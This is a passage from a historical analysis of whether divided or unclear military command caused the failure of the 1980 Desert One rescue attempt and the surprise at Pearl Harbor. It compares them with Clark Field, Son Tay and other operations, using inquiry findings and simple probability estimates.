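The arrangements changed again shortly before the mission. On 12 April Gast became deputy commander, a title the air component commander had held since early in the planning. Just before the force left, the air component commander became on-scene commander at Desert One. That post implied he would have the radios and other means to control the site, but Holloway's group found that he did not fully have them.

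It is harder to show how this confusion over command affected the preparations. The group warned that long-lasting improvised arrangements often bring in tasks from several sources and confuse the people who must carry them out, but it gave no example of Gast and Pittman issuing conflicting orders. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that, for about two months, the officer who believed he led the helicopters did not attend the commander's planning meetings.

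### Training in separate places

Training improved the force. The first joint exercise, on 18 and 19 December, went badly. Helicopter crews struggled to navigate at night, and nine pilots soon left the force. More joint exercises followed in January and February. By 8 February the commanders and planners had some confidence that they could carry out a rescue, and they regarded the last major exercise, on 25 to 27 March, as a success.

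But the different crews seldom worked through their mistakes together. Vaught kept control of joint training at his Pentagon headquarters, which sent instructions by message. Two of his advisers coordinated some of the work at the desert site, but both had other jobs outside the task force, and neither was responsible for the training as a whole.

The C-130 and helicopter crews did not brief together before every exercise or review it together afterward. Some C-130 crews flew straight home and sent in their comments. Vaught held conferences a few days after exercises, which Holloway's group thought very useful, but these were for commanders and staff. The group would have put the deputy commander in charge at the desert site, with perhaps three or four extra people to help him, a small addition to the number who knew about the operation.

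The plan was divided in the same way, with each unit receiving only the parts that Vaught's headquarters thought it needed. As far as Holloway's group could discover, nobody issued a complete final plan before the mission, although some parts existed in writing, including an annex on the weather. The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings as a group but had no document to study afterwards. For secrecy, they also did without the staff who would normally have examined the plan for them.

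Early on, the planners had considered asking a few experienced outsiders to criticise their plan, but decided against it for the same reason and reviewed it themselves. A written version would have given an outsider something to check and been a natural place to record who commanded whom.

Desert One entered the final plan late. The task force had known of the site since January, but Vaught did not judge it suitable for refuelling until 7 April. The trial on 13 and 14 April tested the refuelling with only part of the force. His staff thought the crews had practised desert operations enough and bringing everyone together again would risk exposing the mission. On 15 and 16 April Vaught met his commanders in the Pentagon to review the plan, including the command arrangements. The senior officers therefore had at least one chance to settle who would be in charge at the site, but some of the helicopter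 pilots evidently never learned who it was.

### The flight on 24 April

The eight helicopters flew under complete radio silence. Their crews were to signal one another with lights where they could, and to take the absence of radio messages as a sign that all was well.

About two hours after take-off, the crew of helicopter 6 saw a warning that a rotor blade might be failing. The hollow beam inside each blade held pressurized nitrogen, and a loss of pressure could mean a crack. The crew landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the aircraft, as normal procedure required. Helicopter 8 picked them up and continued alone.

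The warning was less alarming than it looked. Holloway's group found that this model of helicopter had flown 38,216 hours by the end of 1979 without a crack in any of those beams. The Navy had sent 43 blades for inspection after similar warnings, and all were sound. The same warning had appeared during training for the rescue. The group suggested that an established squadron, with its own staff, might have investigated it and told the pilots what it usually meant. The pilots could then have made a better-informed choice, though the group did not claim that they would have flown on. This is one of the few cases in which the improvised organisation of the helicopter force may have contributed directly to the loss of a helicopter.

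About an hour later the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust. The flight leader and one other helicopter turned back out of it and landed. The leader told Vaught about the dust over a radio that was difficult to intercept. Vaught asked whether the mission could go on. The leader thought it could, and Vaught told him to continue.

None of the other crews could hear this conversation. The leader did not know whether they had flown on or returned to the carrier. He also did not know that helicopter 8 had rescued the crew of helicopter 6. The helicopters that continued came out of the first cloud and entered a second, larger and thicker one. Six reached Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late, including the one with the hydraulic failure.

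### Helicopter 5

Helicopter 5 had been flying for about four hours when several of its flight and navigation instruments failed. It was in the second dust cloud and out of sight of the other helicopters. The pilot judged it unsafe to continue and turned back to the Nimitz. When he turned back, he was about 50 nautical miles from the far edge of the dust and 55 minutes from Desert One, where the weather was clear.

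The helicopter pilot who turned back did not have the weather information that the crew of the leading C-130 had. He also did not know how many helicopters were still on their way, so he could not tell that the mission might depend on his. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report treats the missing weather information as the main reason he turned back, but lists two other influences.

One was that the dust had surprised him. Vaught's weather team had a table, drawn from a 1970 survey, of how often suspended dust occurred in different parts of Iran in each month, and this information had been available to the task force since December. But the weather team belonged to the intelligence section and did not meet the aircrews. An intelligence officer took the forecasts to the pilots, who could not question the forecasters directly. The helicopter pilots said that nobody had told them about the dust, and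 the C-130 pilots had not known about it either.

The other influence was uncertainty about Iranian radar. An unevaluated report had reached the helicopter crews directly, and it contradicted the intelligence analysts' conclusions. Vaught heard about it only after the mission. The secrecy rules had not stopped this report from reaching the crews, though they kept the dust table from the people who needed it.

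Holloway's group thought the force had safe enough ways to give the pilot more information. The Nimitz could have sent him everything he needed over secure radio. The original, secret version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff report also suggested that the C-130s could have reported the weather at Desert One by code word. C-130s could also have guided the helicopters from the coast, as they had in the 1970 Son Tay raid. The C-130s had better equipment for navigating at night and could fly slowly enough to stay with the helicopters. The task force expected clear weather and thought guide planes would complicate the flight without much benefit.

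The pilot, who had trained to keep radio silence, did not ask about the weather. The flight leader did not learn that helicopter 5 had turned back.

It is not certain that the pilot would have continued if he had had better information. In one passage, the group recorded him saying that he probably would have, and in others that he would have. By the time the group asked him, he knew that one more working helicopter would have allowed the mission to go on. His instruments had also failed, and he would still have had to fly through the remaining dust without them. But the group pointed out that he could have managed without them in the clear air beyond the dust. At Desert One he could then have taken replacement equipment from the helicopter with the hydraulic failure.

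### Orders at Desert One

The first C-130 to reach the site carried the on-scene commander, a team to direct the aircraft and another to watch the road that crossed the landing area. It landed on its third attempt, after avoiding a vehicle. The road team then stopped a bus carrying 44 people and set fire to a fuel truck, whose driver escaped in a pickup. The planners had expected traffic and had a procedure for it, so the men went on preparing for the helicopters.

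The helicopters' lateness upset the arrangements on the ground. The flight leader was supposed to land first but arrived last. The deputy commander of the helicopter forces never arrived, because he had turned back with helicopter 5. (The review mentions his post only when it describes his absence, not in its account of the organisation.) Pilots who landed before their leader had no quick way to find out who was in charge.

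The site had an on-scene commander, but he had no recognisable command post, no staff and no runners to carry his orders. Sixteen C-130 engines and twelve helicopter engines were running, and the spare radios did not arrive until the third C-130 landed. Nobody in an important job wore a distinguishing mark, because the planners were confident that the main people would recognise one another. That may have been true of the senior officers, who had met at conferences and in the Pentagon, but it was less reasonable to assume it of crews who had often trained and reviewed their work separately.

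This confusion did not affect the decision to call off the mission. When Vaught learned that only five helicopters were fit to continue, one fewer than the plan required, he asked his commanders at the site to confirm that they could not manage. They did, and he ordered the withdrawal. Holloway's group recorded no dispute about who could make this decision. The planners had considered the question in advance, and officers at the top of the chain answered it.

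Men of the rescue force were already on board the C-130 when the helicopter hit it. Eight men died and five were injured, and ammunition began to explode. The on-scene commander was away from his radio, talking to others. His operator reported the collision, but the message was incomplete and gave no call sign. Support bases started calling to find out what had happened and where, and their calls blocked other messages.

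The on-scene commander decided to put everyone on the remaining C-130s and leave the helicopters behind. Some of the helicopter pilots questioned this order before obeying it, because they did not recognise the authority of the men giving it.

The pilots had good reason to ask. The task force had instructed them to fly the helicopters back to the Nimitz if the mission was abandoned, and to protect the secret documents and equipment on board. Now a man they did not know was telling them to do something different, near a fire, on foreign soil. The group did not estimate how much time the questions took, and it attributed no death or injury to them. The episode is clear evidence that the pilots did not recognise the man's authority, but not that this had serious consequences.

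In two of the helicopters, the men responsible for the secret material dealt with it properly. The other three helicopters were close to the fire, and when the men responsible for the material in them tried to go back, they were told to board the C-130s at once. That order conflicted with their instruction to protect the material, but both came from a single chain of command, not from different principals.

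The on-scene commander had ordered a quick departure to protect his men and the remaining aircraft, and Holloway's group found no sign that he knew about the material. The group calculated that there had been more than 20 minutes to deal with the material, but accepted that going back could have led to more deaths. A deputy or a runner could have told the commander about it while there was still time to decide.

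### Which failures came from secrecy

The rescue force suffered from both unclear command and very strict operations security. The two problems are hard to separate because secrecy was one reason for keeping command informal. Holloway's group nevertheless named the improvised organisation and operations security as two distinct concerns behind most of the major issues. Many of the failures can be sorted by asking whether a clear, well-known chain of command would have prevented them under the same secrecy rules.

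Clearer lines of command would not have helped the pilot of helicopter 5. He knew who led his flight, and nobody doubted that Vaught or the flight leader could order him to continue. They could not use that authority because neither knew he was in difficulty, and the radio rules discouraged everyone from talking. The planners had also let each pilot decide for himself when to turn back, and the flight leader had seen no need for more precise rules. That may have been a poor decision, but it did not result from confusion about who was in command. Secrecy also explains most of the failure over the dust table, because the task force kept the forecasters away from the crews to protect the secrecy of the mission.

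A clearer chain of command would have helped more with the leadership of the helicopters. Vaught could have put Pittman in charge of them, or told him that he was not in charge, without telling anyone new about the mission. Clearer command would also have helped more with the confusion at Desert One. Armbands and a fixed command post would not have endangered secrecy there, because any Iranian close enough to see them would already have seen the aircraft.

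The force never held a full rehearsal, partly because Vaught's staff feared that gathering the whole force in one place would expose the operation, and partly because no officer at the training site had the job of bringing the crews together, even for the exercises they did hold. Smaller steps, such as having the C-130 and helicopter crews review each exercise in the same room, depended more on having someone to organise them than on relaxing secrecy.

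The group found secrecy the hardest subject to judge. The rescuers had to surprise the captors, who might otherwise move or kill the hostages, and the secret held until the aircraft had left Iran. Nobody can say how far Vaught could have relaxed the rules before the secret leaked. The group still concluded that most of its suggested changes would have been safe with a more precise security plan and a standing task force to apply it. This conclusion seems more convincing for a few coded messages on the night than for a full rehearsal, which would have put many more people and aircraft in one place beforehand.

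The public version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff report softened this criticism. The secret original called for "greater selectivity and flexibility" about secrecy, while the version released in August called for "slightly greater" selectivity and flexibility. The public version also added "slightly" to two other criticisms of the restrictions. Holloway had described the changes as deletions, with occasional rewording for continuity or to protect sensitive subjects. The three additions serve neither purpose in any obvious way, and someone who read only the public version would underestimate how far the group thought the restrictions should have been relaxed.

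### Odom's memorandum

Odom was an Army officer on the National Security Council staff. He read the complete report and wrote about it to his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, sometime between late July and early September 1980. He promised Brzezinski a candour that Holloway's group "could not afford". He disputed little in the report's list of major issues, although he thought it was too hard on some aspects of secrecy and too gentle about command at Desert One. He disagreed mainly about who was responsible.

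Odom read the report as blaming Vaught, but he thought its evidence also implicated several other people, beginning with Jones, the Chairman. Jones had taken Pittman from his own staff instead of selecting a Marine helicopter unit with its commander, which ensured that the arrangements would be improvised. He had also brought in Gast, and no one had defined Gast's role in relation to Pittman, the Navy or the rest of the Air Force. Odom suspected that Gast's close relationship with Jones made it hard for Vaught to control Gast.

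Odom blamed the Navy for the missing component commander. He said the Navy routinely avoided such appointments to stay out of truly joint organisations, and noted that the new Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force had no naval component commander either. He wrote that the Joint Chiefs had always avoided the question of who was responsible for joint training, and he blamed them and Jones for failing to use the task force arrangements they already had. He said rivalry between the services had prevented an effective joint task force from emerging in 1977. He also blamed the intelligence agencies for a slow start, and Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, for allowing the weak structure.

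If Odom was right, a better command chart would not have been enough. Vaught formally had authority over everyone in the task force, but some of the people he depended on had been chosen by the Chairman, Jones, and still had a connection to him, and the Navy had supplied helicopters and crews without an officer to answer for them. Vaught would have needed to overrule Jones's men or demand a commander from the Navy, and a two-star general might reasonably have hesitated to do either. On Odom's account, command was unclear partly because the services and the Joint Chiefs had never fully handed it over to Vaught.

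The group's own evidence partly supports Odom. Pittman first became involved outside Vaught's task force, on the instructions of the Joint Staff's director of operations, and the two officers who coordinated training in the desert still had duties elsewhere. But the planners had said they made these arrangements because they needed a force quickly and wanted few people to know about it. Gast's recent service in Iran was a sensible reason to consult him. Odom offered no direct evidence that Gast resisted Vaught, and he only suspected that relations between Vaught and the Navy were strained.

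Odom also had reasons to read the report as he did. He and Vaught belonged to the same service. He was already arguing for a new Middle East command, which he said interservice rivalry was blocking. In a handwritten note, he told Brzezinski that the report could support "very large initiatives". But he also accepted some blame for encouraging Brzezinski's confidence in the rescue after seeing too little of the rehearsals. Another official, Denend, told Brzezinski on 4 September that he did not seriously disagree with any of Odom's conclusions.

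The two accounts led to different remedies. Holloway's group recommended a permanent counterterrorist joint task force under the Joint Chiefs, with its own staff and some forces, and a panel of experienced officers to criticise future plans. Odom liked the idea of a panel but doubted that the task force would be legal, because the National Security Act of 1947 required forces to operate through a unified commander, an officer in charge of all the services in a region or for a particular purpose. Six years before the reforms of 1986, he thought the country needed a national military staff that could give orders to those commanders and to the services.

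## Whether one clear commander would have changed either outcome

We can judge how much the command arrangements mattered by imagining a change to them and nothing else. Suppose that early in 1941 Roosevelt had put one officer in charge of all Army and Navy forces in Hawaii, with the same aircraft, weather and messages from Washington. Or suppose that Vaught had appointed one officer to lead the helicopters in November 1979 and made sure everyone at Desert One knew who ran the site. If events would probably have turned out the same way, the confusion over command did not cause the failure.

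The answer depends partly on what we hold fixed. A single commander in Hawaii would still lack information that never left Washington, but could have information that only one of the services there held, because sharing it between them is part of a single commander's job. For Desert One, the secrecy and radio rules stay the same, because relaxing them would be a different reform. In both cases, the imagined commander must be an ordinary competent officer who believes what officers believed at the time.

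The answer also depends on what counts as the outcome. A single commander in Hawaii might have saved ships and lives even without stopping the raid. A rescue force that got beyond Desert One might still have failed in Tehran.

### How much ocean the patrol planes could search

The best chance of defeating the raid was to find the Japanese carriers the evening before. The Navy Court's report, printed by the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, described how carriers usually made a surprise attack. They would be about 700 miles from the target at dark, steam towards it overnight and launch their planes at dawn. A search plane that saw them before dark could give up to 12 hours' warning.

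Nobody knew which direction an attack would come from, so a full search had to cover a circle with a radius of 700 miles and a circumference of about 4,400 miles. If a crew can see 25 miles to each side, one plane covers a strip 50 miles wide, and the whole circle takes about 88 planes. The same planes and crews could not fly every day, so the Court doubled or tripled the daily number and concluded that a continuing search needed 180 to 270 planes. *Reopen the Kimmel Case* (Gannon, 1994), an article defending the admiral, gives similar figures of 84 planes for one complete search and 250 for a continuing one.

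Kimmel and Bellinger testified that 49 naval patrol planes were fit to fly in early December, while Bloch put the number at 36. A single commander could have added the Army's six long-range B-17 bombers, but the Army had little else to offer. Its 20 B-18s were useful only close to shore, and an Army staff officer complained that it was hard to see anything in the water from them.

| Aircraft | Share of the circle on one day (84 needed) | Share in a continuing search (250 needed) |
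|---|---|---|
| 36 naval planes | 43% | 14% |
| 49 naval planes | 58% | 20% |
| 49 naval planes and 6 Army bombers | 65% | 22% |

Unifying the command would have added very little to the search. With all 55 aircraft, one commander could have searched about 80 degrees of the compass day after day, a little less than a quarter. He could have covered nearly two-thirds for a single day, but that would have helped only if he had known which day to choose. The war warning came ten days before the attack, so a commander who responded by sending up everything he had would probably have worn out his planes and crews before the Japanese arrived.

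A dawn search to 400 miles needed fewer planes, about 50 a day or 100 to 150 in all. The Court estimated that it would have given at most two hours' warning, and that assumed the Japanese launched from 400 miles. They launched from slightly more than 200, according to *Pearl Harbor and the Kimmel Controversy* (2000), the Naval Historical Foundation's proceedings of a debate among historians and retired officers. Search planes timed to reach 400 miles at dawn might have flown past the carriers in the dark.

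### Whether he would have looked north

The attack came from due north. The historian Gordon Prange argued in 1986 that Kimmel should have searched there, because pre-war studies had identified the north and northwest as the most dangerous directions. Gannon checked the studies and found they had not. The estimate Martin and Bellinger signed in March 1941 predicted a dawn attack from within 300 miles, but named no direction. An Army study that August rated the whole western half of the compass most likely and the quarter between north and east least likely, which put due north on the boundary between the two.

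Kimmel's senior air commander, Vice Admiral William Halsey, and his intelligence officer, Lieutenant Commander Edwin Layton, expected any attack to come from the Marshall Islands, to the southwest. On 27 November Layton met the Hawaiian Air Force's intelligence staff and urged them to scout the Marshalls and two islands further west (Bradsher 2018, *Prologue to Pearl Harbor*). The two services cooperated well that day, but they focused on the wrong part of the ocean. Kimmel thought rough winter seas would deter a fleet from taking the northern route, and he doubted that Japanese carriers had the range for it.

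Some evidence points the other way. Bellinger's operations officer, Logan Ramsey, testified that the patrol wing thought an attack was most likely to come from the northwest. In drills it always sent the squadron that was most ready to search the 45 degrees between northwest and north. Covering that sector would have taken about 11 planes a day, or 31 in rotation, and the Navy had that many. The Japanese came in along the sector's edge, so even this search might have missed them.

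But Ramsey and Bellinger already worked for Kimmel. If their opinion did not reach or persuade him, the division between the Army and the Navy was not the reason.

Kimmel also objected to searching only one sector, because an enemy who learned the pattern would come from another direction. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who succeeded him as fleet commander, agreed. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the Joint Committee's findings by the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, supports their concern. For several days before the attack, the Japanese force tracked American patrol planes by their radio signals and knew they were all to the southwest.

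A commander who ordered a continuing search and chose its direction at random would have covered the north about one time in five. Kimmel had rejected such a search after long consultation, and Halsey wrote after the war that any admiral "worth his stars" would have done the same. If we allow an even chance that another commander would have ordered one, the chance of watching the right part of the ocean is roughly one in ten. Someone who gives more weight to Ramsey's drills could reasonably choose a higher figure, but it is hard to justify one that makes finding the carriers likely.

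### Other explanations for the surprise

The best-known explanation that does not depend on command is Roberta Wohlstetter's, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, the information that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the much larger mass that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards, but before the attack the noise hid them, and people noticed the information that fitted what they already expected.

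According to the Central Intelligence Group, many witnesses told the Joint Committee that only a very small percentage of the available information pointed to Pearl Harbor. The committee accepted that hindsight made the important items stand out more, but still thought that Kimmel and Short had enough information to judge the danger correctly.

On 6 December the FBI gave Army and Navy intelligence officers a transcript of a telephone call between someone in Japan and a member of the Mori family in Honolulu. The caller in Japan was interested in aircraft flights, searchlights and ships, and the speakers also mentioned flowers, which looked like a code. The Navy wanted its linguists to study the transcript, and Kimmel did not see it until after the attack. Short saw it that evening, and he and his intelligence chief decided that it was nothing to get excited about. A single headquarters would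 have had the same puzzling transcript and no more time to work it out.

Wohlstetter's argument weakens the case for a single commander but doesn't refute it. The committee listed seven kinds of warning that the two men had between them, including the missing carriers, the Mori call and the submarine. One staff could have compared all seven, but it would also have had to sort through the irrelevant information from both services.

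Another explanation is that Washington withheld the most useful intercepted messages from Hawaii. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic traffic, a source they called Magic, and several messages concerned Pearl Harbor. Tokyo had asked its agents to report exactly where ships were berthed, and on 15 November it told them to report at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra secrecy. Codebreakers translated that message on 3 December, but nobody sent it to Hawaii.

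Kimmel insisted afterwards that if he had seen the request for berthing positions, he would have set aside his war plan and ordered a full search. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he would still have had too few planes to search for long. The committee thought Washington should have sent the messages, but called it "problematical" what the commanders would have done with them. It pointed out how badly the commanders had misunderstood each other when using the intelligence they did have.

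Divided authority in Washington was one reason intelligence was withheld from Hawaii. The Army distrusted the security of its own codes, and Sherman Miles, by then the Army's intelligence chief, believed that the Navy would promptly give Short whatever he needed. Within the Navy, Stark and his director of war plans thought that Kimmel was already receiving Magic, and neither man checked in more than six months. Appointing one commander in Hawaii would not have corrected these problems in Washington.

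The most persuasive rival explanation is the shared belief that Japan would strike somewhere else. Kimmel had written in February 1941 that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, so the idea was familiar. But when the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour of such a plan, the Navy Department told Kimmel that it did not believe the rumour and saw no sign of an attack in the foreseeable future. When radio intelligence lost track of the Japanese carriers in December, he accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. Officers of both services in Hawaii, and their superiors in Washington, shared the belief that made this estimate plausible, and a single commander would very probably have shared it too.

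### What a single commander would have had to decide

Kimmel deliberately decided against routine distant searches, which advocates of unified command overlook if they argue that a single officer would at least have had to decide who searched. But nobody in Hawaii decided how the defenders should make up for the missing search.

The Joint Committee observed that each commander's mistaken belief about the other's precautions implied that an attack from outside was possible. A single commander who had given up the distant search would have known that radar was his only early warning. He could have run it for longer and put trained officers in the Information Center, with little effect on the fleet. This is a better argument for unified command than the one based on patrol planes, because the radar was already there and it worked.

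The radar gave about 50 minutes' warning. That was too little time to organise a search, because standing orders put most patrol planes on four hours' notice and only six on 30 minutes' notice, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Patrol Wing TWO Report for Pearl Harbor Attack*. If Short had ordered a higher alert, some Army fighters could have met the bombers in the air.

The Navy Court doubted that more readiness on the ships would have helped, because their anti-aircraft guns reached full fire within moments. But the court was judging its own service. Even a short delay mattered, because bombs or torpedoes hit every battleship moored beside Ford Island within the first minutes, according to the Naval Historical Foundation. Nobody can say how many lives greater readiness would have saved, because the toll depended heavily on where one bomb fell. About half of the American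 dead, 1,177 men, died when that bomb set off the forward magazine of the battleship Arizona.

The result also depends on which officer would have been in charge. Short said the news that Japanese consulates were burning their codes would have affected him more than anything else, and that he would have ordered a more serious alert. Kimmel had the news and did not think it vital. The committee called his failure to tell Short "inexcusable", but if Kimmel had commanded everyone, the man in charge would have had the news and it might have changed nothing. There was testimony that one of Short's intelligence officers had heard about the code-burning from naval sources and told Short, though the committee's minority thought this unproven.

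Unified command would have made a clearer difference after the raid. The Army recovered a chart of the Japanese carriers' positions from a crashed plane that day, but the Navy did not see it until the afternoon. Kimmel said he did not receive the radar track of the departing aircraft until two days later. A single headquarters would probably have used this information sooner. That might not have been good for the Americans, because they had only two carriers at sea near Hawaii and the Japanese had six.

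Divided command therefore explains very little of the failure to find the carriers. We can be fairly confident of this, because there were so few aircraft that any commander would have been unlikely to find them. Divided command explains more of the unreadiness on Oahu, perhaps a substantial part, but we can't be confident of this, because a single commander would have known about the gap in his defences and might still have thought Hawaii was safe enough to leave it open.

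### The direct causes of the abort in Iran

The Joint Chiefs of Staff report blamed the abort directly on helicopter failures and poor visibility, and removing either would have prevented it. Without the dust, helicopter 5 would have arrived, and with one fewer breakdown, six usable helicopters would have arrived despite the dust. Holloway's group wrote that its proposals for better command at the site "would not have influenced the outcome".

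That sentence concerns only the arrangements on the ground at Desert One. By the time better arrangements there could have helped, two helicopters were missing and a third was beyond repair. The organisation of the whole force was also improvised, but the group said only that it could not measure how a better one would have affected the mission's success.

The verdict is consistent with the finding that helicopter 5 might have continued if its pilot had known the weather ahead was clear. The pilot never reached Desert One, so better control on the ground there could not have helped him, and he lacked the weather information because of the radio rules, not because command was unclear.

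The group may also have meant only the abort when it wrote of the outcome. The collision that killed eight men came afterwards, and better control on the ground might have made it less likely. The group did not claim this, and it did not say in its account who was directing the moving helicopter or whether confusion over authority played any part.

### Whether eight helicopters were enough

The mission fell short by one helicopter. Planners had raised the number from four to eight as the rescue force grew, and their analysis of 18 months of records for this model seemed to show that eight was an acceptable risk. Holloway's group thought an unconstrained planner would have asked for at least ten, and as many as twelve based on peacetime records. The Nimitz had room for a few more, and Desert One had enough fuel for ten.

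A simple calculation illustrates what the extra helicopters were worth. Suppose that each has the same probability *p* of being usable at Desert One, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The probability that exactly *k* out of *n* are usable is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* helicopters from *n*. With eight helicopters and *p* at 75%, the chance of exactly six is 31%, of seven 27% and of eight 10%. Adding these gives a 68% chance of having at least the six that the plan required.

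| Helicopters launched | Chance of at least six if each is 75% likely to be usable | Chance if each is 62.5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 37% |
| 10 | 92% | 69% |
| 12 | 99% | 88% |

The 75% rate is only an example. The 62.5% rate is what happened that night, when five of the eight helicopters remained usable, though one flight is a poor basis for estimating a rate. In both columns, two more helicopters make a large difference.

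The assumption that the helicopters fail independently is false. They were all the same model, their crews had the same training and radio rules, and, most importantly, they flew through the same dust. Suppose each helicopter is 87.5% likely to be usable on a clear night and 62.5% likely on a dusty one, and half of all nights are dusty. The average is still 75%, but the chance of having at least six of the ten usable falls from 92% to 84%. Spare helicopters protect well against a broken pump or a cracked pipe, but less against something that affects every aircraft at once.

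Clearer command probably would not have produced a bigger helicopter force. Highly experienced helicopter pilots who helped plan the mission thought eight helicopters were enough, and the wish for secrecy also kept the number down. A helicopter commander with a proper staff might have argued for ten, but nothing in the review shows that anyone wanted to make that argument and lacked the standing to do so.

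### What a clear helicopter commander might have saved

The best case for blaming unclear command concerns helicopter 6, which its crew abandoned after the rotor-blade warning. There was reason for caution, since the wider family of helicopters had suffered 31 cracks in the beams inside the blades, three of which had led to crashes. But a 1974 analysis by the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had found that a cracked blade would hold together for about 27 hours at 120 knots. The Air Force then allowed its own helicopters of this family to fly for up to five hours after a warning, at speeds up to 130 knots.

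Helicopter 5 turned back 110 nautical miles and 55 minutes from Desert One, which implies a speed of 120 knots. At that speed helicopter 6, two hours into a flight of nearly 600 miles, had about three hours of flying left. Even with the dust delays the other helicopters met, it could have reached Desert One within the Air Force's five-hour limit, but with little of that time left for the next stage. An officer with a proper staff and clear command of these Navy and Marine crews might have found the Air Force rule and decided in advance whether to use it.

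Clearer command might also have helped helicopter 5 indirectly. The C-130s crossed the Iranian coast near the helicopters and at about the same time, and Holloway's group thought that C-130 guides would most likely have brought helicopter 5 to Desert One. One officer in charge of both kinds of aircraft might have seen that guiding the helicopters required only a small detour, but he would have had the same forecast of clear weather and so might not have thought guides were needed.

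A sixth usable helicopter would have allowed the mission to continue but would not have guaranteed success. The plan needed eight hours of darkness and had about one hour in reserve, but the helicopters arrived late and used up most or all of that hour. The group warned that leaving Desert One so late could have endangered the next stage and led to something worse than an abort.

Unclear command at the Desert One site almost certainly did not contribute to the abort, because the helicopters were lost before anyone there could affect the result. Unclear command during the preparations probably contributed a little, mainly because nobody had the job of investigating the blade warning. This second judgement is much less certain, since a well-informed crew might still have abandoned the aircraft.

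## What other operations show about unified and divided command

Pearl Harbor and Desert One were both failures, which limits what they can show about command. Governments appoint inquiries into who commanded whom after disasters, not successes, so if the lines of authority in a successful operation were just as muddled, there is unlikely to be a record of it.

Studying only failed operations can make muddled command look like a cause of failure when it isn't. Suppose that 60 of every 100 operations have muddled command, and that one in ten operations fails whether or not command is muddled. Inquiries would examine the ten failures, find muddled command in six of them, and might well conclude that it was the main cause. Nobody would have studied the 54 operations that had muddled command and succeeded.

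People looking for faults may also find more confusion than the participants remember. Valliere (1992), in *Disaster at Desert One*, notes that Colonel James Kyle, the on-scene commander, and Colonel Charlie Beckwith, who led the ground rescue force, mentioned no confusion about who was in charge at the site. But the confusion was among the helicopter pilots, who did not know who Kyle and Beckwith were. Holloway's group also found that Pittman, a Marine colonel, had believed he was in charge of the helicopters. Pittman told Valliere in 1991 that he had only been a liaison officer and had assumed that General Gast was in charge. He meant to deny that there had been confusion, but his account makes the command of the helicopters look even less clear.

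Other operations partly test whether confused command is the main cause of such failures. If it is, forces with one clear commander should usually avoid them, and forces without one should seldom do well.

### Clark Field, 8 December 1941

The closest comparison with Hawaii is the Philippines on the same day. The Army there had known about Pearl Harbor for almost nine hours when Japanese aircraft reached Clark Field, its main bomber base, and found the planes on the ground. The bombers and fighters belonged to the Army's Far East Air Force under General Lewis Brereton, who answered to General Douglas MacArthur, so using them did not require another service's agreement.

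*The First Days of War*, a chapter of the Army's official history, pieces together the morning from conflicting memories. By Brereton's account, he asked at about five o'clock for permission to bomb the Japanese airfields on Formosa, now Taiwan. MacArthur's chief of staff, General Richard Sutherland, told him to prepare and wait, and Brereton got much the same answer twice more. At about eight the bombers took off without bombs to avoid being caught on the ground. Later that morning MacArthur left the decision to Brereton, who called the bombers back to Clark to load for a raid that afternoon. The fighters landed to refuel.

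At about 11:45 the Army's air warning centre near Manila sent Clark a teletype warning that enemy aircraft were approaching. The message may never have arrived. An officer at the centre also telephoned an unidentified junior officer at Clark, who said he would pass the warning on. The first bombers came over about half an hour later. By the end of the day the Army had 17 of its 35 B-17 bombers left and had lost 53 of its P-40 fighters. Japan lost seven fighters.

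The cause is still disputed. Sutherland once said that Brereton had wanted photographs of Formosa first, but another time said that he had insisted on them himself. MacArthur said in 1946 that he knew of no proposal to attack Formosa, although on the day itself he had told Washington that he would attack it the next morning. An earlier raid would probably have failed, because Japan had more than 500 aircraft on Formosa and the B-17s would have had no fighter escort. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most historians mainly blame MacArthur, but there was never an official investigation.

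Army and Navy forces in the Philippines also worked by cooperation, and this delayed the Army somewhat. A Navy radio operator in Manila picked up the news of Pearl Harbor at 2:30 in the morning, but Sutherland heard it from commercial radio an hour later. The delay hardly mattered because the main Japanese air attack was still many hours away. The more damaging failures occurred within one service and under one commander. One of them, a lost warning, resembles the Army's mishandling of its own radar report on Oahu.

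In the Japanese attack on the Philippines, the Army and Navy worked by agreement, without a common commander. The Army's bombers kept to targets north of the 16th parallel, and the Navy's aircraft attacked Clark and the other airfields further south. The divided command did no harm, and by luck it helped. Fog on Formosa delayed the Navy's planes, so the Army's arrived first. American aircraft took off to intercept them, failed to find them, and were back on the ground when the Navy's planes appeared.

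### Two rescue raids

In November 1970 American troops landed at Son Tay, a prison camp near Hanoi, to free about 50 prisoners of war. One officer, Brigadier General LeRoy Manor, commanded both the Army and the Air Force personnel. Unlike the force at Desert One, the whole force had rehearsed together thoroughly. The raiders carried out their plan, but the North Vietnamese had already moved the prisoners.

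A note to Odom's memorandum describes Son Tay as the first joint operation run by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Odom blamed the Chairman's personal appointments for much of the confusion in 1980, but ten years earlier a force run from the same office had performed well. Son Tay failed because of faulty intelligence. The prisoners were no longer in the camp, so neither a clear chain of command nor more rehearsal could have made the rescue succeed.

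Critics of Desert One often contrasted it with West Germany's rescue of hostages from a hijacked airliner at Mogadishu in October 1977, which Radvanyi (2002) recounts in *Operation Eagle Claw*. A single standing counter-terrorist unit stormed the aircraft, so questions of authority between services did not arise. But the task was also far easier, because the hostages were in one aircraft on an airfield and the Somali government had let the Germans in.

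### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect the Kurds and keep Iraqi aircraft out of the north. They had a common commander. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, describes a task force with American and Turkish co-commanders, in which the American had authority over the American units from both services.

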